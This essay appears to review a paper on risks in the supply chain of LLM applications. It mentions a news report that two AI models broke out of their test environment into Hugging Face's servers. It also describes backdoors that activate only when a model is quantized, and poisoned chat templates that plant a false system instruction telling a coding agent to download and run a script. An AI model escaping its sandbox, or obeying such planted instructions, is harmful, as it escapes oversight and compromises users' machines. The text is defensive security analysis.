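LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, isolating the build steps and signing its Docker images so that users could check where they came from. On 21 October attackers published another malicious version. LiteLLM engineer Mateo Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to a master key that the company had accidentally made public in May. Staff removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key. The attackers used it to obtain the access token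 of the account that owned LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, then switched off the restrictions on releases and published their malware through the official process. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule the same week to publish bug fixes faster. Checking the signature would not have exposed the malware, because a signature shows only that a release came from the official process.

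*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of publishing the release, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run at the owners' expense, and here too the models worked as intended.

### Why opening a model can run code (R8)

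Model files can include code as well as the numbers that make up the model. Many use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. Opening a harmful file can therefore run an attacker's program before the user asks the model anything.

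A repository on a model hub can also include its own Python code, usually because the model has an unusual design. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs such code only if the developer turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. Nguyen and colleagues found developers who had turned it on in the same line of code that loaded a model whose files a security scanner has marked as unsafe.

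Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the model's weights and a short description of how to arrange them, so loading a file doesn't run any code from it. The format can't remove a backdoor trained into the model, because the backdoor is in the weights. It also doesn't cover the chat template, which is stored in a separate file. The template is a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads.

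For R8, Hu and colleagues cite *Models Are Codes* (Zhao et al., 2024) for the claim that harmful models can easily get past the hub's security scan. Zhao and colleagues ran their own detector for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The detector found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. The study was good evidence when Hu and colleagues wrote, but Hugging Face has since grown to several times that size, and attackers have found hiding places other than pickle files.

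Model hubs can also be attacked. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and got into Hugging Face's servers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* and ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

### Flagged models and malicious models

Two measurements from 2026 give very different impressions of how dangerous model hubs are, because they count different things.

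Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 flagged Hugging Face models from a database run by the security company Protect AI and searched GitHub for their names. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in the code of 5,040 repositories. In the code patterns they analysed, nobody checked where a model came from or cleaned it before loading it.

A repository can name a flagged model without anyone having run it. The flagged model mentioned most often, in 350 repositories, is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. When Nguyen and colleagues left out test files and kept only Python code, 817 of the 5,040 repositories remained. A model can also be flagged when its developer had no bad intent. The flagged model with the most fine-tuned descendants is YOLO11, an image recognition model that Ultralytics developed and published under its own name.

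The danger in a flagged file can reach models fine-tuned from the original, but often doesn't seem to. The researchers found that 136 flagged models had 419 fine-tuned descendants, of which 43, or about one in ten, were also flagged. The true proportion may be higher, because scanners hadn't checked every descendant. Developers can leave the unsafe file behind by saving their version in Safetensors. One flagged sentiment classifier had 24 descendants, but only four used Safetensors, and most had never been scanned.

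Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, looked for *malicious models*, meaning models published to do harm. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two attackers. All five were in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. They had 2,428 downloads in total. The "victims" in the title are these downloads, but Düzgün points out that one person can download a model several times.

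Two of the five contained a Windows program for controlling someone else's computer, hidden after the end of the model's data, which the loading software does not read. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model's answers would begin with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. In models from the other attacker, a trigger phrase made the template insert a false system instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script. Neither attack used the weights. Düzgün's repair tool removes the hidden material and leaves the weights unchanged, which supports the premise as well as LiteLLM does.

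Five in 3.27 million is a minimum, not an estimate of the total number of malicious models. Düzgün's method looks for suspicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files without running the model, so it can't find a backdoor in the weights. The count also excludes malicious pickle files, models that Hugging Face had already removed, and private repositories. A template that was harmless on the day of the scan can also change the next day, as one of these attackers showed.

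The two studies suggest different precautions for the tenancy team. Flagged models are common enough that the team should routinely choose Safetensors and leave `trust_remote_code` off. Known malicious GGUF models are rare, but their templates could affect an app even if its weights pass every check, so the team should also read the template, which is usually short.

### The rest of the application (R10)

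The paper's example for R10 is an unreliable car camera, which would be just as much of a problem in a car without a language model. In an LLM application of 2026, the other parts are more likely to be tools that the model can use. These include plugins, which connect the model to outside services, and agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them.

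A bad skill can do more harm than a bad camera because the agent may follow its instructions. If the tenancy team added a skill for writing letters to landlords, the skill could also tell the agent to send each contract to a third party. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu et al., 2026) checked 31,132 skills from two online marketplaces with an automated detector. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, and skills with scripts were about twice as likely to have one as skills with written instructions alone. A skill can have a vulnerability without being part of an attack, and some of the findings will be wrong because the detector relies partly on a language model's judgement. Liu and colleagues considered 5.2% of the skills bad enough to suggest malicious intent.

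A model can also harm the software around it. In 28 of the 529 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues studied, a program used the model's output without checking it. In one case, LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, ran Python code that a model had written, so anyone who could manipulate the model through a question could run commands on the server. An example like this would have strengthened the paper's case for R10.

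The AI Risk Repository doesn't support the paper's claim that 24% of safety issues arise at the system level. MIT researchers compiled the repository from other people's lists of risks, and its first version, from August 2024, contained 777 entries from 43 documents. The 24% appears to be the share of entries in the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations", so it measures how often people had written about such risks, not how often problems occurred. The repository also uses "system" differently from the paper. Its category includes AI that pursues its own goals, has dangerous capabilities or is hard to interpret. These are mostly properties of a model, so if anything, the figure shows how much attention people were paying to the model.

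### The paper's advice on applications

Hu and colleagues recommend that every application have a test report covering its intended subject and its security. For the tenancy app, the report could give the share of deposit clauses the app judges correctly and list the attacks the team tried. This is sensible, but a report covers only the version tested. If the team tested its app on 23 March and rebuilt it the next morning with an unpinned copy of LiteLLM, the report would not describe the program users received. The report should at least list the exact version of every component.

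They also recommend stronger scanning of uploaded applications, especially of built-in functions that can access a user's device. This would help against harmful code in model files, but less against a poisoned chat template, which may contain only ordinary text addressed to the model. Better scans also achieve little if developers ignore the results. The models that Nguyen and colleagues traced already had public warnings, so it would probably help more if loading software blocked flagged files unless the developer chose to override the block.

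The paper doesn't consider that a scanner is also a component with a supply chain. LiteLLM's attackers got in through a security scan, and a more thorough scanner with access to the same passwords would have been no safer. More usefully, Dholakia and Jaff suggest running the scanner where it can't read any secrets and waiting before installing new versions of anything. PyPI blocked the March releases within 40 minutes and the October one within two hours, so waiting a day would have kept out all three. But security fixes also arrive as new versions, so a team that waits a day for every update spends an extra day exposed to publicly known flaws.

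## Whether checking each component separately is enough

The paper's fourth premise is that some risks appear only when components are combined, so even careful checks of each component would miss them. The best test of this premise is R9, in which a model behaves well until someone compresses it. The malicious LiteLLM releases instead illustrate the third premise, that flaws upstream reach the people downstream, since a careful check of those releases could have found the malware.

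### How rounding can hide a backdoor (R9)

Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. In its simplest form, a weight w becomes

ŵ = s × round(w / s)

where s is the step between neighbouring values. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.1 × round(2.6) = 0.3, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.1 × round(3.4) = 0.3. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 ends up as the same stored value. (Real methods choose the step separately for each small block of weights, and some space the values unevenly.)

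An attacker can use this freedom by starting from a model that is harmful when quantized and shifting the original weights within their intervals until the *full-precision* model, the one with unrounded weights, behaves well. The quantized model stays exactly as harmful. The tenancy team could test the full-precision file for weeks and learn very little about the version on renters' phones, because a safe original and a harmful one can round to the same compressed model.

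Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, carried out the first attack of this kind on large language models, using models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In the most extreme case, they attacked StarCoder-3b, a model that writes code. At full precision, 82.6% of the attacked model's programs were free of the tested security flaws, but after 8-bit quantization only 2.8% were. The original StarCoder-3b scored 70.5%, so a developer comparing security scores would have preferred the attacked version. Testing its programming ability would not have revealed the attack either, since the quantized model solved 19.8% of the problems on a standard test, compared with 20.2% for the original. The security test covered only four kinds of Python flaw, the same ones the attack had targeted.

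This attack relied on quantization methods that round by a fixed rule, which lets the attacker calculate each interval exactly. The most popular GGUF methods instead adjust the rounding step to fit each block of weights. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that estimating the intervals is enough. They tested three models and nine GGUF formats, and report that full-precision and quantized behaviour differed by 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content into answers and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

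GGUF also adds a link to the supply chain. Quantizing this way takes more computing power, so a third party often does it and uploads the result for others. The user can still receive a harmful model even if the third party is honest, the quantization software works correctly, and the original model passes its tests.

### Agents, adapters and wrong guesses

The attack is harder to carry out on agents. Liu and Yan (2026) applied the 2024 method to an agent in *AGENTQ*, but the quantized agent made about five tool calls instead of one, and ordinary software would have rejected them. They then confined the changes to fewer layers and tested six models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks. None of the models reacted to the attacker's trigger at full precision, but after quantization they reacted in 76% to 100% of the tests. These figures are for the quantization format, out of three,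 that worked best for the attacker in each case, so the average user would face a lower risk. In a simulated banking task, the quantized agent copied private account details into an outgoing payment every time, and the full-precision agent never did.

The agent attack still worked 87% of the time with another common quantization method, AWQ, but never with GPTQ, in which the rounding of one weight depends on its neighbours. Liu and Yan tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters and do not claim that any public model contains such a backdoor.

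An attacker who uploads a model can't control how other people will compress it, and a backdoor built for one format may not work in another. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) trained two translation models to swap terms for friend and enemy in military messages, but only when quantized to an 8-bit format. In that format, the models swapped 84% and 86% of the terms. In a 4-bit format called NF4, the first model still swapped 46%, but the second swapped only 5%. In two other 4-bit formats, both models swapped less than 7%.

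Choosing an unusual format might therefore protect the tenancy team, but not reliably, because an attacker can target several formats at once. A drop in translation quality might be a better clue. At full precision, the attacked translation models scored 5 to 6 points lower than the originals on BLEU, which measures translation quality on a 100-point scale, and a careful buyer could notice that. The messages were also synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

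The strongest evidence for the fourth premise comes from an attack in which the attacker never touches the model itself. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that specialises a larger model for one job. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built adapters that respond to the rounding errors quantization introduces into an ordinary, trusted model. With the full-precision model, their content moderation adapter wrongly approved 7.33% of requests in a forbidden category, the same share as a benign adapter. With the quantized model, it approved between 48% and 94%, depending on the quantization method.

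Across three tasks and the five methods used in training, the adapters succeeded 48% to 100% of the time. They succeeded less often with tools not used in training, at 40% to 78% for 4-bit quantization and 12% to 16% for 8-bit. Here the trusted model and the quantization software are each harmless, and even the adapter and model together are harmless until someone quantizes the model.

### Testing the version that people will use

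Li and colleagues propose a simple remedy in which a developer gives the full-precision and quantized versions the same questions, with known answers, and counts how many answers change from right to wrong after quantization. In their tests, this check caught the malicious adapters 99% to 100% of the time and rejected benign ones at most 4% of the time.

So the fourth premise is true, but it doesn't show that we need the measure of influence between components that Hu and colleagues call for. The tenancy team could catch these malicious adapters just by testing the exact combination of model, adapter and quantization it plans to release, and repeating the test whenever one of them changes.

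The test does depend on asking the right questions. Li and colleagues used 60 questions for each type of answer they checked, including the type under attack. Liu and Yan's agents behave normally after quantization unless the trigger appears, and the team testing them wouldn't know the trigger. This is a concrete case of R12, the risk that real use will differ from anything in the tests. As the paper states it, R12 applies to every program and is more a limit on testing than a risk of its own. It limits tests of the finished application as much as tests of its parts, so looking at the whole chain doesn't remove it.

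A defence that needs no knowledge of the trigger would help. In *REQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) run each part of the quantized model and its full-precision counterpart on 50 harmless prompts. They find the directions in which the outputs differ most, then add a correction that restores the full-precision behaviour in those directions. They tested this defence, ReQOR, on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters against three attacks. The 2024 attack made a quantized Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, and a newer one, from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), made it refuse all of them. ReQOR reduced both refusal rates to below 1%.

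In most cases ReQOR kept the attacks' average success rate below 4%, and the worst result was 11.34%. It also worked against a different type of attack, which plants extreme weights so that the weights around them round to zero. ReQOR reduced that attack's success rate from 68.17% to 0.33%, while an older defence, which adds random noise to the weights, reduced it only to 58.67%.

The full correction takes up about 30% of the memory that quantization saves. On average, the test models needed 9.74 GiB at full precision, 2.81 GiB after quantization and 4.90 GiB with ReQOR. A smaller correction needs only 2.90 GiB but lets a few more attacks through. ReQOR also uses the full-precision model as its standard of good behaviour, so it would presumably preserve any backdoor that already works there. Someone who has only a GGUF file would first have to find the original full-precision model. Seo and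 colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around the defence.

### Training methods (R6) and the advice on compression

R6 is the risk that a training method causes problems when the model is later compressed. The paper's example is *active learning*, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label. Hu et al. had found in 2021 that active learning could make a quantized model easier to fool with slightly altered inputs. That finding has little to do with pre-training, which needs no labels. It might matter in fine-tuning, where a company could pay people to judge only its model's lowest-confidence answers, but the 2021 result doesn't show whether the same thing would happen there. The paper's advice to prefer semi-supervised active learning, which also uses unlabelled examples, is of limited use for the same reason. R6 also includes attackers manipulating active learning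 so that it selects harmful examples, a risk already covered by R1.

A more relevant example is *unlearning*, or further training to make a model forget something, such as dangerous knowledge. Liu and Yan mention earlier work showing that quantization can undo it. The one-weight example suggests why. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.34 to 0.26, quantization rounds both values to 0.3, and the change is lost. No attacker is involved, and a developer who tested only the full-precision model would believe the unlearning had worked.

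For model preparation, Hu and colleagues suggest that developers consider *quantization-aware training*, which imitates the rounding during training so that the model loses less accuracy later. This can help an honest developer, but it doesn't protect someone who downloads a model from a dishonest developer. Egashira and colleagues (2024) point out that early attacks on image classifiers used it to plant the backdoor. Dardini and colleagues write that it doesn't solve the problem of testing one version and releasing another.

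It may be more useful as a repair. Li and colleagues trained their malicious adapters further on the quantized model, using at most 256 trusted examples per task. The attack's average success rate fell from 75–99% to 0–6%. The tenancy team could do this with a few hundred lawyer-checked clauses, but it would have to repeat the training for each quantization setting.

The paper's other suggestion is to mark inputs the model is uncertain about before compression, because its answers to them are the most likely to change. This makes sense for accidental changes. If a model scores "lawful" only slightly above "unlawful" for a deposit clause, a small rounding error can reverse the answer. Marking is less reliable against an attacker, who can train the model to change answers it gave with high confidence. Li and colleagues measured how strongly their adapters favoured the right answer. At full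 precision, the function-calling adapter had already moved towards the attacker's answer, so marking uncertain inputs might have given some warning, but most of the moderation adapter's preferences stayed close to the honest adapter's.

### How far flaws travel

The third premise is that upstream flaws reach people downstream. The LiteLLM compromise showed that this sometimes happens, but how often is harder to establish. In their follow-up to the 2024 paper, Ma and colleagues built a dataset called LLMSCBench by collecting 3,859 applications from Hugging Face and tracing the models, datasets and libraries they depend on.

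Of the 109,211 models in the dataset, 98,436 (90.1%) trace back to just 161 root models. A flaw in one of those 161 could in theory reach hundreds or thousands of descendants. But the way the models were collected may exaggerate this concentration. The dataset starts with the 2,975 models that applications named and adds every model related to them by fine-tuning. Almost all of the 109,211 are included because they share a family with another model, so the 90.1% doesn't measure how concentrated Hugging Face is as a whole. Most of the family trees are shallow, with at most two generations of fine-tuning, though one is 40 generations deep.

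Libraries are easier to trace because applications usually list them in a file. Ma and colleagues report that 49% of the applications depend on at least one library with a known vulnerability, though attackers could not necessarily exploit all of these applications. A keynote at NDSS (2026), a security conference, described a format in which developers can state that a known flaw in a library does not affect their own project. Working this out automatically is still unsolved. Pillow, a Python library for handling images, had the most critical vulnerabilities in LLMSCBench, with 36. Some of those could be dangerous if the tenancy app uses Pillow to open photographs from strangers, but probably not if it only uses Pillow to resize its own logo. Fixes exist for 1,152 of the 1,229 library vulnerabilities, so many developers could reduce the risk just by updating.

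Ma and colleagues could trace lineage, the record of what a component was made from, for only 68 of 2,406 datasets (2.82%). For models, they relied on pages written by the uploaders, who can leave out a parent model by mistake or on purpose. If a popular dataset turned out to be poisoned, it would be hard to tell which other datasets were affected, let alone which models.

LLMSCBench also lists problems that users reported on discussion pages. Only three of the 325 model issues concern adversarial attacks, but this is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a user can only report what they notice and a good backdoor is hard to notice. Some of the labels are doubtful as well. One "hallucination" is a quantized Llama model that sometimes returned an empty answer. Ma and colleagues compared it with a different Llama model instead of its own full-precision version, so they can't say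 whether quantization was to blame. The totals don't add up either. The paper gives 1,555 issues in all, but its parts come to

50 + 325 + 18 + 1,229 = 1,622

for applications, models, datasets and libraries.

The larger limitation is that LLMSCBench maps dependencies without tracing whether harm passes along them. Upstream flaws can reach people downstream, but a dependency alone doesn't show that they will. When researchers have traced a flaw, it often didn't persist. Most of the fine-tuned descendants of the models Nguyen and colleagues flagged were not flagged themselves, and Dardini and colleagues' second translation model lost nearly all of its backdoor in the wrong format.

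### The influence chain

In the 2025 version of the paper, the authors write the influence chain as

C₀ –(R₀, α₀)→ C₁ –(R₁, α₁)→ … → Cₙ

Each C is a component, each R is the type of risk that passes to the next component, and each α is its severity. The small numbers count the steps, so R₁ here is not the R1 of the paper's list. The LiteLLM compromise would look like this:

Trivy –(tampered release, α₀)→ LiteLLM –(tampered release, α₁)→ Mercor –(stolen data, α₂)→ Mercor's customers

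This is a handy way to write down what happened, and it shows that the type of risk can change along the way, from malicious code to a breach of confidence. But the paper aims to measure influence, and that would require defining α, which has no unit. For the step from LiteLLM to Mercor, α could stand for the number of stolen passwords, the money lost or the share of Mercor's data that the thieves took.

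They also give no rule for combining severities, and the choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Take two chains with two steps each and invented severities between 0 and 1:

| Chain | Severities | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Chain B is worse if we multiply the α values, and chain A is worse if we take their maximum, so the choice of method affects which chain a team would fix first. Multiplying makes sense if α is the fraction of a harm that survives each step. The maximum makes more sense if α is the damage done at each step and we care about the worst step.

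Real supply chains also branch, so a separate line for each path would count an organisation twice if the attackers reached it both directly through Trivy and through LiteLLM. The notation also leaves out the probability that a harm is passed on. For example, a developer who had pinned an older version of LiteLLM was downstream of a very severe flaw but was unharmed by it.

Dardini and colleagues have measured a ratio that could serve as α for one kind of link. They divide an attack's strength in the format the user chose by its strength in the format the attacker expected. When the user chose NF4, the result was 46.33 / 83.99 ≈ 0.55 for one translation model and 5.46 / 86.44 ≈ 0.06 for the other. This α has a clear meaning, and multiplying by it is reasonable. But it differs about ninefold between two models doing the same job, so a single standard severity for quantization would not work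 in the chain.

In 2024 Hu and colleagues planned to write a comprehensive survey of supply chain risks, design metrics for how components influence each other, and develop defences such as data selection methods that are harder to attack. Neither the survey nor a working metric seems to have appeared by December 2026. LLMSCBench could supply the components and the links between them for such a metric. It also scores flaws in libraries using CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities, and 207 of these flaws score 9 or higher. But a CVSS score doesn't measure how much of the harm from a flaw reaches the next component. Models and datasets have no comparable public register of flaws, and Ma and colleagues call for one.
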